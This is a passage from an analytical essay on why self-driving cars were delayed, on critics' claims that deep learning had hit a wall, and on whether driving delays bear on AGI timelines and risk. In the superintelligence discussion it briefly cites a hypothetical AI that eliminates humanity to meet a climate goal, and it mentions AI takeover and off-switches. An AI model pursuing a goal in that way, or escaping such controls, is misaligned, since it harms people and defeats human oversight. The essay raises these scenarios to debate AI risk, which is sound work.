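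Companies could also cite the pandemic, as Ford did when it postponed its launch to 2022. Brooks rejected this excuse for the industry's forecasts. He argued that new technology always meets some unexpected obstacle, and that the forecasters were wrong not to allow for one.

Money ran short mostly because of the delays, and the shortage then caused further delays. A self-driving programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more and earns almost nothing until its cars can run without a safety driver. Each lost year made the next harder to fund, and several companies stopped before they found out whether their technology would have worked.

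### The end of Argo and Cruise

Argo AI, the start-up developing Ford's self-driving system, closed in October 2022. It was backed mainly by Ford and Volkswagen and had begun carrying passengers in Miami with safety drivers on board, but it could not attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Jim Farley, by then Ford's chief executive, said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off and that Ford would not necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Ford moved its engineers to driver assistance, which it could sell immediately.

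Cruise got much further, and by August 2023 it had permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On the night of 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

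This was a true edge case, and the software's main error came after the first impact, when the car should have stayed still. Management then made things worse, as at Uber. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first shown officials the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed this but later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November.

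GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The main competitor by then was Waymo, which had opened its San Francisco service to everyone that June.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020. Brooks refused to call it driverless, because remote staff monitored the cars and Waymo would not say how many cars each employee handled. The service was also tiny. For several years, anyone outside a few American suburbs and neighbourhoods could reasonably think that robotaxis had failed.

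Waymo expanded quickly after that. It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 US cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo admitted riders gradually in some of them and opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone in October, according to its *From the road* (2026). The count may now be 15, since Waymo was carrying an initial group of riders in Las Vegas by October.

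California publishes the most detailed figures. State data show that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was 50% more than a year earlier, but still far fewer than Waymo envisaged in March 2018, when it planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years and said they could make about a million trips a day.

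Growth has also been uneven. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in the middle of 2026, and rides fell over the summer. From July to September, 47.9% of its California miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, and these empty miles cost money. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that cars may have been driving around new areas to prepare for opening there.

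The state data also help in assessing Brooks's objection about remote staff. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the quarter, which is about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. That rate puts the software at between two and three nines of reliability per mile, though its record on serious crashes is far better. A robotaxi can usually stop and ask for help, which is a large part of how Waymo could open a service before its software could handle everything. Karpathy similarly objected that companies had moved the human driver out of passengers' sight. He admitted to knowing no specifics about Waymo, and one request every 200 miles is hard to reconcile with anything like continuous remote driving.

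Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in five metropolitan areas, using 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. This is the company's own analysis, but the distance is more than 200 times what Google's fleet had covered by 2015. By RAND's reasoning, that is more than enough to detect so large a difference in injuries.

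Waymo's safety record is harder to judge on deaths. RAND's test requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total is close to that, but its summary combines deaths with serious injuries. RAND's benchmark also averages over all American roads and vehicles, including rural highways and motorcycles, while Waymo's cars drive mostly in cities. A fair test would need a human death rate for the same kinds of street.

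### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla's robotaxis arrived more than four years after Musk's 2020 deadline. In April 2025 he told investors that Tesla would start selling rides in fully autonomous cars in Austin that June, with 10 to 20 cars. He also said the service would be in several cities by the second half of 2026 (Mathews, 2025). The service opened in June 2025, but with safety drivers on board.

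Tesla took a long time to remove its safety drivers. In May 2026 Carscoops reported that only 20 Teslas had carried passengers without a safety driver in the previous week, according to Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies partly on public sightings. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by early September the same site counted more than 200, compared with more than 4,000 Waymos. That month Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

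By November Tesla was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, so Musk kept the part of his 2025 promise about several cities. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had human supervisors because of California's rules. California allows robotaxis, and Waymo carries most of its passengers without supervisors under the same rules because it has different permits from Tesla.

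At the start of December, Robotaxi Tracker put Tesla's whole fleet at more than 1,300 cars but did not separate driverless cars from supervised ones. Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not said whether that included supervised driving. Even if all the miles were driverless, they would be less than 4% of Waymo's total and too few to learn much from about serious crashes.

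Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar. Cameras are cheaper, and Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's program, expects its approach to eventually become more widespread than Waymo's. American regulators are investigating crashes of customers' Teslas in fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility, including a crash that killed a pedestrian. Those cars were using Tesla's supervised software, so the investigations provide only indirect evidence about its robotaxis.

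China followed a similar pattern, with small demonstrations around 2020 and real services some years later. At the end of 2020 the start-up AutoX said it was running driverless taxis in several cities, but Brooks noted that only its employees could use them, for demonstrations. By the autumn of 2025 Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, were also charging for driverless rides by then.

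### What has still not arrived

GM and Waymo promised robotaxi services for 2018 or 2019. Waymo now runs one in many cities, but GM does not. Brooks was too pessimistic when he predicted in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo offered roughly that in San Francisco by 2024, unless its use of remote helpers disqualifies it.

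The larger promises remain unmet. Human drivers still provide most ride-hailing trips in the United States. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis assumed that Tesla owners would be able to send their cars out to work as taxis. They cannot do so yet, although Musk still plans to make it possible with a software update. A million robotaxis is now one of the targets in the pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025.

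Nobody has built a level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can. Waymo's robotaxis work only within their operating areas, and the company prepares each new city separately. It is also unclear how soon robotaxis will pay for themselves. Karpathy said in October 2025 that Waymo's were not yet economical after counting the cost of the cars and the whole operation. He also disputed that self-driving had taken a decade, because he won't consider it to have arrived until people no longer need to get a driving licence.

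## What did critics mean by saying deep learning had hit a wall, and were they right?

Engineers blamed much of the robotaxi delay on the number of rare situations on the road. Some critics thought self-driving cars failed in those situations because of how deep learning works. They expected that more data and faster computers would not fix the problem, and that other kinds of AI would have it too. If they were right, the delay was evidence about AI in general.

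Gary Marcus made the most detailed version of this argument in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, published in January 2018, two months before the Uber crash. He listed ten weaknesses of deep learning and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". Marcus is a psychologist who had studied how infants learn rules, and Uber had bought his machine-learning start-up in 2016.

### What a neural network learns from its examples

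Marcus argued that deep learning needs far more examples than people do. He made up the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. Anyone who hears the definition once can tell whether they have any schmisters. A deep learning system of 2018 could not learn from a definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012, needed about a million labelled pictures to learn roughly a thousand categories. A driving situation that arises once in a million miles provides far fewer examples.

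The systems also did badly when conditions differed from their training. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained networks to play Atari video games such as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that one of these systems failed if they changed the height of the paddle or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that it had never learned the concept of a wall or a paddle. He had the same worry about self-driving cars. In a 2016 interview, which he reprinted in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), he suggested that software trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto might not cope with New York.

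Small changes to the input could also fool a network that otherwise did well. Researchers had tricked image-recognition systems into mistaking lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, and a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added irrelevant sentences to a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 models dropped from 75% to 36%.

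People cope with the unfamiliar partly through common sense. A driver who has rarely seen a parade will wait for a crowd in the road. Marcus feared that a self-driving car might not recognise the crowd as people. He also gave examples of everyday questions that people can answer without training, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning.

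### Interpolation and extrapolation

Marcus traced many of these weaknesses to a single cause, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small neural networks to output the same number they were given, f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks gave correct answers for some even numbers that were not in the training data, but failed on all the odd numbers. For example, a network given 15 output 14.

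The reason is visible in binary, where 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so during training the last digit of the right answer was always 0. "Copy the number" fits those examples, but so does "copy every digit but the last and write 0 there", and nothing in the data favoured the rule Marcus had in mind.

Interpolation means handling a new case that lies among the training examples, and extrapolation means handling one that lies outside them. Marcus counted both as generalisation, while some journalists kept that word for extrapolation. A car trained on thousands of stop signs on roadside poles only needs to interpolate to recognise another one in drizzle, at a slightly different distance. Marcus described a harder case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus. A Tesla running its most advanced driver-assistance software came upon a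 person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. The software recognised neither the person, whom the sign partly hid, nor the sign, which was out of its usual place, so the human driver had to take over.

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is easy to apply to odd and even numbers but much harder to apply to roads. If Tesla's training data had included enough school crossing patrols, a hand-held stop sign would have been an ordinary case. More varied data can therefore turn extrapolation into interpolation, and the main dispute is over how far this works. Marcus thought the real world was too varied for anyone to collect examples of everything. His opponents expected that large enough networks with enough data would learn the general rules.

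In 2018 he concluded that the field should keep deep learning as one tool among many and that AGI would require others as well. He also warned that if driverless cars disappointed, the whole field of AI could fall sharply in popularity and funding. In the same passage, he remarked that apocalyptic fears about AI still seemed to be science fiction.

### Predictions of an AI winter

A much blunter version appeared that May in Filip Piekniewski's blog post *AI winter is well on its way* (2018). It got nearly 250,000 views, and Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC picked it up. Piekniewski, an AI researcher promoting his own rival design, argued that deep learning does not scale. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. He thought networks a thousand times larger probably existed by 2018, but doubted that they were even a hundred times as capable. He also cited a chart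 of computing use from the AI company OpenAI to argue that image recognition improved little once networks used more than 100 times AlexNet's computing. Game-playing programs could use far more, but only because they generated their own practice data in simulation.

Piekniewski thought deep learning's problems were clearest in self-driving cars. He pointed out that Tesla had not made its coast-to-coast drive, and he considered the Uber crash the biggest blow to the AI bubble. He concluded from the NTSB's preliminary report that the software had spent seconds trying to identify Elaine Herzberg when it should simply have avoided her. Much of the failure came from choices by Uber's engineers, so the crash supports his criticism of the design better than his criticism of deep learning.

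Some of his other evidence was flimsy. He noted that Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, had gone from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018, and took this as a sign of fading confidence. He gave no date for the winter he predicted, comparing it to a stock market crash, certain to come but impossible to time. In an October 2018 update, he argued that continued enthusiasm did not count against him because hype lags behind reality. This made the forecast very hard to test. He also wrote in the update that AI had still not solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge, then added within about a week that OpenAI had done it.

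In the summer of 2018, The Verge's *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock* reported that self-driving systems might take decades to avoid accidents reliably, and that experts such as Marcus were bracing for an AI winter. Its reporter asked Ng whether a self-driving car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could if the person was on a crossing, but suggested asking people "to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI for such cases. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks feigned disbelief at this suggestion, because the industry had promised cars that would fit into existing traffic.

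According to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018), Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated that a launch in the early 2020s would require safety drivers' interventions to fall by more than 60% every year. He did not believe that progress was anywhere near that fast. The magazine put the improvement at 20% in some years and less than 10% in others. Cutting interventions to a tenth takes about two and a half years at 60% a year, but about ten years at 20%. Karpathy's later estimate of two or three nines in five years works out to a 60% to 75% reduction in failures each year. By that rough measure, Tesla matched the pace that Moore thought unrealistic and was still late.

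Other writers expected a change of technique. Hao (2019) tracked the vocabulary of AI research over 25 years in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that a different technique had dominated each decade and that the same should happen in the 2020s, so the era of deep learning might soon be over.

### From late cars to doubts about superintelligence

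The Economist's leader *Driverless cars are stuck in a jam* (2019) blamed the delay on Silicon Valley hype "and the limits of AI". In June 2020, Tim Cross wrote in the same magazine that researchers were starting to wonder whether the technology had hit a wall (*An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, 2020). He thought that self-driving cars might never arrive, and that worries about AI making lorry drivers obsolete, let alone threatening human survival, seemed overblown. Cross was therefore treating AI's disappointing results as a reason to doubt the warnings. Self-driving cars were only one of his examples, alongside slow progress in medicine and companies that struggled to put AI to use. He considered a full AI winter unlikely.

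In January 2020 the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* reported "a general feeling of plateau" in the field. It said that people had taken talk of AGI and of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* less and less seriously as the 2010s went on, because even the best systems could do only a narrow range of tasks. It listed driving among the complex tasks that machines had mastered, and did not blame self-driving cars for the growing doubt. An anonymous researcher told the BBC that specialists had become especially sceptical about AGI, while the public increasingly saw AI as sinister.

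Bostrom had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same years. In spring 2020, he said that deep learning had progressed faster than he expected and that superintelligence now seemed closer, according to Fortune's *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump* (2020).

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a careful account of why people had expected too much. She opened with the self-driving cars that had failed to appear by 2020, then quoted the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had imagined in 1984 that autonomous vehicles would "fail to roll" and that money for anything connected with AI would dry up.

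Mitchell blamed overconfidence on four fallacies. People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. They assume that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines, although walking down a crowded pavement has proved harder to automate than chess. They describe programs with words like "learn" and "understand", and then take those words literally. They also think of intelligence as pure calculation, separate from the body, emotions and culture.

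Mitchell used the fourth fallacy to argue against superintelligence warnings. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that such stories assume a machine far cleverer than people but without basic common sense, and that nothing in psychology suggests one is possible without the other. Her objection concerns whether a superintelligence would be dangerous in this way, so its validity doesn't depend on when robotaxis arrived.

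### Did an AI winter follow?

AI boomed by most measures. The main machine-learning conference sold out within minutes in 2018. Stanford HAI's *State of AI in 9 Charts* (2022) shows that publications on machine learning and on pattern recognition had each more than doubled since 2015. Quartz's *Annual corporate investment in AI is 13 times greater* reports that corporate investment in AI, including mergers and share offerings, rose from $79.6 billion in 2018 to $276.1 billion in 2021.

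The number of newly funded AI companies did fall, from 1,051 in 2019 to 762 in 2020 and 746 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022). But private investment more than doubled in 2021, and the number of funding rounds of at least $500 million rose from four to 15.

Corporate investment then dropped by 31% in 2022, to $189.6 billion. *The prospect of an AI winter* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed defining a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment. The 2022 drop was well short of that, and left investment at more than twice its 2018 level.

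Self-driving companies had their own winter. Oreskovic (2022), in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, described a once popular sector that had lost direction, in the same month that Argo AI closed. So funders, at least, seem to have treated the trouble as specific to cars. McDermott's fear that a failure there would cut off money for all of AI did not come true.

### Did bigger networks stop getting better?

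GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a good test of Piekniewski's claim about scaling. It had 175 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as AlexNet. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and it could then translate, answer questions and write passable articles without separate training for each. Piekniewski was right that extra computing does little without extra data, but he was wrong to think that only simulated games could supply enough. Ordinary text could too, because the next word serves as the label and nobody has to label anything by hand.

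GPT-3 also weakened Marcus's point about schmisters. In OpenAI's tests, it could use an invented word sensibly in a sentence after being given the definition. Training it still took a vast amount of text, but it no longer needed thousands of examples of each new thing.

The slogan that deep learning had hit a wall came later than the disappointment over self-driving cars, with which it now seems associated. Marcus's essay in Nautilus appeared on 10 March 2022, four years after the Uber crash, and mainly targeted language models. OpenAI's researchers had found that these models predicted text better as they grew, and called this pattern "scaling laws". Marcus replied that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that the pattern might stop. He cited research in which larger models did no better on some measures of truthfulness and common sense, and wrote that the field might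 already be close to diminishing returns. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had prompted GPT-3 with a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released eight months later, made the slogan look badly timed, but it did not settle the argument, because a fluent, popular system can still make things up. The mathematics that AI systems did in 2026 is a harder test of the critics' claim, because Marcus had written in 2022 that deep learning on its own struggled even with arithmetic.

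On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

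Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, so a system that merely averaged expert opinion would have got this wrong.

A defender of the 2018 argument could be right that each step in these proofs resembles steps in older ones, and that only the combination is new. But in that case interpolation can prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, so being restricted to interpolation is no longer much of a limitation.

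Several narrower predictions are easier to mark.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Piekniewski, 2018: probably nobody still believes that end-to-end deep learning could solve driving | Wrong. Tesla has bet its robotaxis on it, though most robotaxi rides in the US are still Waymo's |
| Domingos, 2019: another technique will replace deep learning in the 2020s | Wrong so far, with three years left |
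| Cross, 2020: self-driving cars may never arrive | Wrong for robotaxis in set operating areas, open for level 5 |
| Cross, 2020: shallow understanding will limit how useful language systems can become | Mostly wrong, though errors still restrict their use |
| Marcus, in *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, after Cruise's accident: people will probably come to see the industry as an "epic fail" | Looks wrong, given Waymo's growth |
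| Marcus, in the same article: private cars will not moonlight as robotaxis this decade | Right so far |

### What the critics got right

Marcus has since defended a narrower claim, telling Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he stood by the same concerns. The narrower claim is still open, but the essay also suggested, wrongly, that scaling was close to its limits in 2022.

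Marcus's better argument is that the successes often combine neural networks with symbolic tools, which are programs that follow exact rules. He had recommended such hybrids for decades. In his Nautilus essay, he cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which pairs neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. He also described a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of 3 to 1 at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time.

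The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly fits this pattern. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a conventional program checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Without that check, nobody could have read the proof carefully enough to trust it. But a proof checker only accepts or rejects what it receives, and the ideas came from Alpöge and a neural network. Marcus had expected the reasoning itself to need symbols, so he was more right about how to make AI trustworthy than about how to make it capable.

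A checker also makes reliability matter much less. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of 1,000. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts and a checker discards the failures, it has a more than 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). The failures only use up computing time. A car can't discard its wrong decisions, and one that made a wrong decision once in 1,000 attempts would soon hit somebody. This is one reason why AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis while robotaxis still covered only parts of some cities. Mitchell's second fallacy is another, since she had listed complex mathematical problems among the things that are hard for people but comparatively easy for machines.

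The critics' original complaint about cars, that they were unreliable in unusual situations, has therefore remained valid even after deep learning got past the supposed wall. In August 2023 Marcus warned in *Face It* that it was reckless to expand robotaxi services without a solution to edge cases. A robotaxi had just driven into wet concrete, and the accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian followed within two months. He also conceded that rain and snow had become less of a problem than in 2016. Part of the remaining unreliability has little to do with learning. Waymo's engineers found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing, and Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that AI can do little about something it can't see. Waymo was criticising Tesla's cameras-only approach, but the point applies to any AI, symbolic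 or not.

Waymo works around edge cases, partly with remote helpers, instead of solving them with software that can reason about any situation, as Marcus thought necessary. A car that stops to request help gets something like a second attempt, but only if its software detects the problem while it is still safe to stop.

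## Does slow progress on driving show that superintelligence is far away?

In May 2019, a month after Musk promised a million robotaxis, Rodney Brooks used the delay of self-driving cars to argue that AGI was a long way off. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An AGI could do anything a person can, including drive, so AGI cannot arrive before software that drives as well as a person does.
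2. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, expects self-driving cars to take another 30 to 50 years.
3. AGI is therefore at least that far off, and probably much further, because driving needs only a small part of human intelligence.
4. The world will have changed so much by then that nobody can say anything sensible today about the dangers of AGI.
5. It is therefore too early to call AGI an existential threat.

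Brooks compared this result with other people's forecasts. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, had put AGI at about 2050, near the start of Urmson's range of 30 to 50 years from 2019, or 2049 to 2069. Eighteen experts in a book by the writer Martin Ford, including Brooks himself, had given an average date of 2099. Brooks, whose own answer was 2200, called them "wildly optimistic" too, although their average was 30 years after the end of Urmson's range. He thought 2099 was too early because he believed that driving is a very small part of intelligence, but the delays in self-driving cars are not evidence for that belief.

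When a reader objected to the word "delayed", Brooks explained that the title was ironic, because only the perception of when AGI might arrive had been delayed. He thought this change of perception was justified and should apply to the warnings as well as the forecasts.

### Does AGI have to wait for the cars?

If AGI means a system that can do everything people can do, it must be able to drive. Cars that can drive themselves anywhere should therefore arrive no later than AGI, but the two could arrive almost together, since a general intelligence might learn to drive in its first week. Someone with good separate reasons to expect AGI by 2035 could also use the same premise to conclude that cars will drive themselves anywhere by 2035. Brooks trusted Urmson's forecast about cars because Urmson had spent more than ten years building self-driving cars. That is sensible, but it makes the argument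 depend on what Urmson meant.

Urmson was estimating how long self-driving cars would take to spread across the roads, not when the first ones would be ready. When a reader quoted four of Urmson's interviews to Brooks in the comments, Brooks accused the reader of "mining words" and insisted that Urmson thought level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. But in one of those interviews Urmson had said the cars would "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". Phasing in takes decades however good the software is, because people keep their cars for a long time.

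Urmson's estimate was therefore largely about how long it takes to replace existing cars, which has no bearing on AGI. Brooks was right that small fleets in limited areas would not meet his standard, and as of December 2026 there is still no level 5 car. His AGI forecast may yet come true, but Urmson's estimate was poor support for it.

The argument that danger is far away because AGI is far away is weaker still. Brooks requires an AGI to be able to do everything, but a system could be dangerous without that. In 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek warned about a machine that could repeatedly improve its own design, which takes research and programming. A system that did both far better than any person but could not drive safely would not be an AGI by Brooks's standard, but it would still be the kind of machine they warned about.

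Brooks also assumed that nobody can think usefully about a danger several decades away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already argued against this in October 2017 in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Borrowing a comparison from Stuart Russell, he wrote that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Some early plans would be wasted because the world will be so different by then, and Brooks could reply that most would be. But that is a reason to choose the early work carefully, and anyone unsure of the date cannot count on having thirty years.

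### Driving may be one of the harder tasks

Brooks called driving "a very low bound" on general intelligence, meaning that a generally intelligent machine would need to do far more than drive. But in the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that a task's difficulty for people is a bad guide to its difficulty for machines, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. The fact that most adults can drive and few can do advanced mathematics therefore doesn't show that driving is easier for a machine. Programmers could get computers to play draughts or do intelligence tests about as well as an adult, but could not give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec thought this was because evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent,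 and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

If Moravec was right, driving could be among the last abilities that machines acquire. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to cars after losing a series of bets. In early 2016 he had bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and he then made about a dozen similar bets because everybody disagreed with him. In *Self-driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) objected to treating driving as an easy problem that AI should solve many years before it automates software engineering. He thought driving could easily be as hard as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder. Waymo alone was in 14 cities by September 2026, so the date in his first bet was too early by about three years at most.

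The cars' main shortcoming was reliability. In *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?*, Piper (2020) reported that Waymo's safety drivers in California had taken over 0.09 times per 1,000 miles in 2018. That is once every 11,000 miles, a little less than a typical American drives in a year. The software could clearly drive in an ordinary sense, but it was nowhere near the human record of about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Kelsey Piper, who also wrote articles for Vox that took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, blamed the delay on rare events and the cost of collecting data about them. She saw no conflict between this delay and her view that the 2010s were a great decade for AI.

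People disagree about whether other work needs this much reliability. Christiano thought driving was unusual because most of it is easy and the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the rare difficult moments. Software engineers can test their work before anyone relies on it. Andrej Karpathy, the former head of Tesla's self-driving work, disagreed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. He said one mistake in serious software can leak the personal data of millions of people, so the engineers who write it need to be about as careful as those who build cars. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and noted that a coding agent would do the equivalent amount of work much faster. Karpathy's years at Tesla had made him more cautious about AI forecasts in general.

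His argument is a good reason to expect delays in selling AI for jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. It is less reassuring about danger, because a system can do harm without being reliable. A hacker who fails 999 times and then succeeds has still broken in, although the failures might have alerted someone.

Patel also noted that each additional robotaxi means paying for another car, while running another copy of a language model costs comparatively little. Karpathy agreed, saying software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". The slow growth of robotaxi fleets is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a capable AI system could spread through computers.

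### Canaries and fire alarms

In a February 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who had called AI systems savants in 2017, proposed several early warning signs for AI. He called them canaries, after the birds coal miners used to take underground to detect poisonous gas. One was self-driving cars, but only once they drove as well as people. The others were AI that could formulate its own learning problems, AI doctors that could do a doctor's whole job, and a voice assistant such as Alexa that could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

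Etzioni explained his motive that October in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He was tired of speculation about whether AGI was five years away or much further, and wanted to put the question on "a more empirical footing". In his view, no canary had fallen yet, so fears of a superintelligence taking over were still hypothetical and distracted people from problems such as unemployment and privacy. He claimed that when a canary did fall, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

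The claim about ample time got the most criticism. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, agreed that AI was far from replacing a doctor but argued that preparing for AGI might take many years, perhaps longer than the time between the first warning sign and AGI. By Etzioni's logic, a government could wait for a local outbreak before it funded any preparation for pandemics. Etzioni had also compared worrying about unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty justifies acting on a tiny probability. The post replied that AGI was unlikely to arrive soon, but still more likely than a house fire, which people insure against.

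Yudkowsky doubted that people would recognise the warning. He described a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought that smoke under a door was better evidence of a fire than an alarm was, and that an alarm was useful mainly because it made leaving socially acceptable. He expected many signs of AGI before it arrived but none that would work like an alarm, because people could always argue about what each sign meant. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that anyone who waited for certainty would not act "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

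He gave a good reason why milestones are easy to dispute. When a machine does something that supposedly required general intelligence, people learn about the task as well as the machine. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that playing chess well doesn't take much general intelligence. Waymo's success with robotaxis could similarly mean that AI has become much better at dealing with the world, or that city driving is manageable with detailed maps, expensive sensors and remote helpers. Delays are ambiguous too, since they may show that driving is hard rather than that AI is progressing slowly.

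The record of Etzioni's canaries since 2020 mostly supports Yudkowsky. Conversation was achieved before self-driving. By 2023 anyone could have a substantive conversation with a chatbot on almost any topic, while the self-driving milestone had still not been met. People did not then agree that the warning had come, and many said that conversation had turned out to need less intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky was less accurate in expecting that it would become acceptable to say AGI might be ten years away only shortly before AGI arrived, if at all. By 2023 Christiano was openly giving a 30% chance that AI able to stand in for human experts would arrive within ten years, and said that the AGI researchers he most respected thought this too low. Either AGI was close by then, or people were more willing to talk about it than Yudkowsky had expected.

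Researchers can still choose better early warning signs than driving. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggested asking experts to map which abilities depend on which others, and then watching the ones that many others depend on. Their past example was the training of many-layered networks, which made fast progress possible in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Driving would probably be a poor choice by this method because, although it depends on many other abilities, few of the abilities that worry people about superintelligence depend on it.

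### Musk as forecaster and messenger

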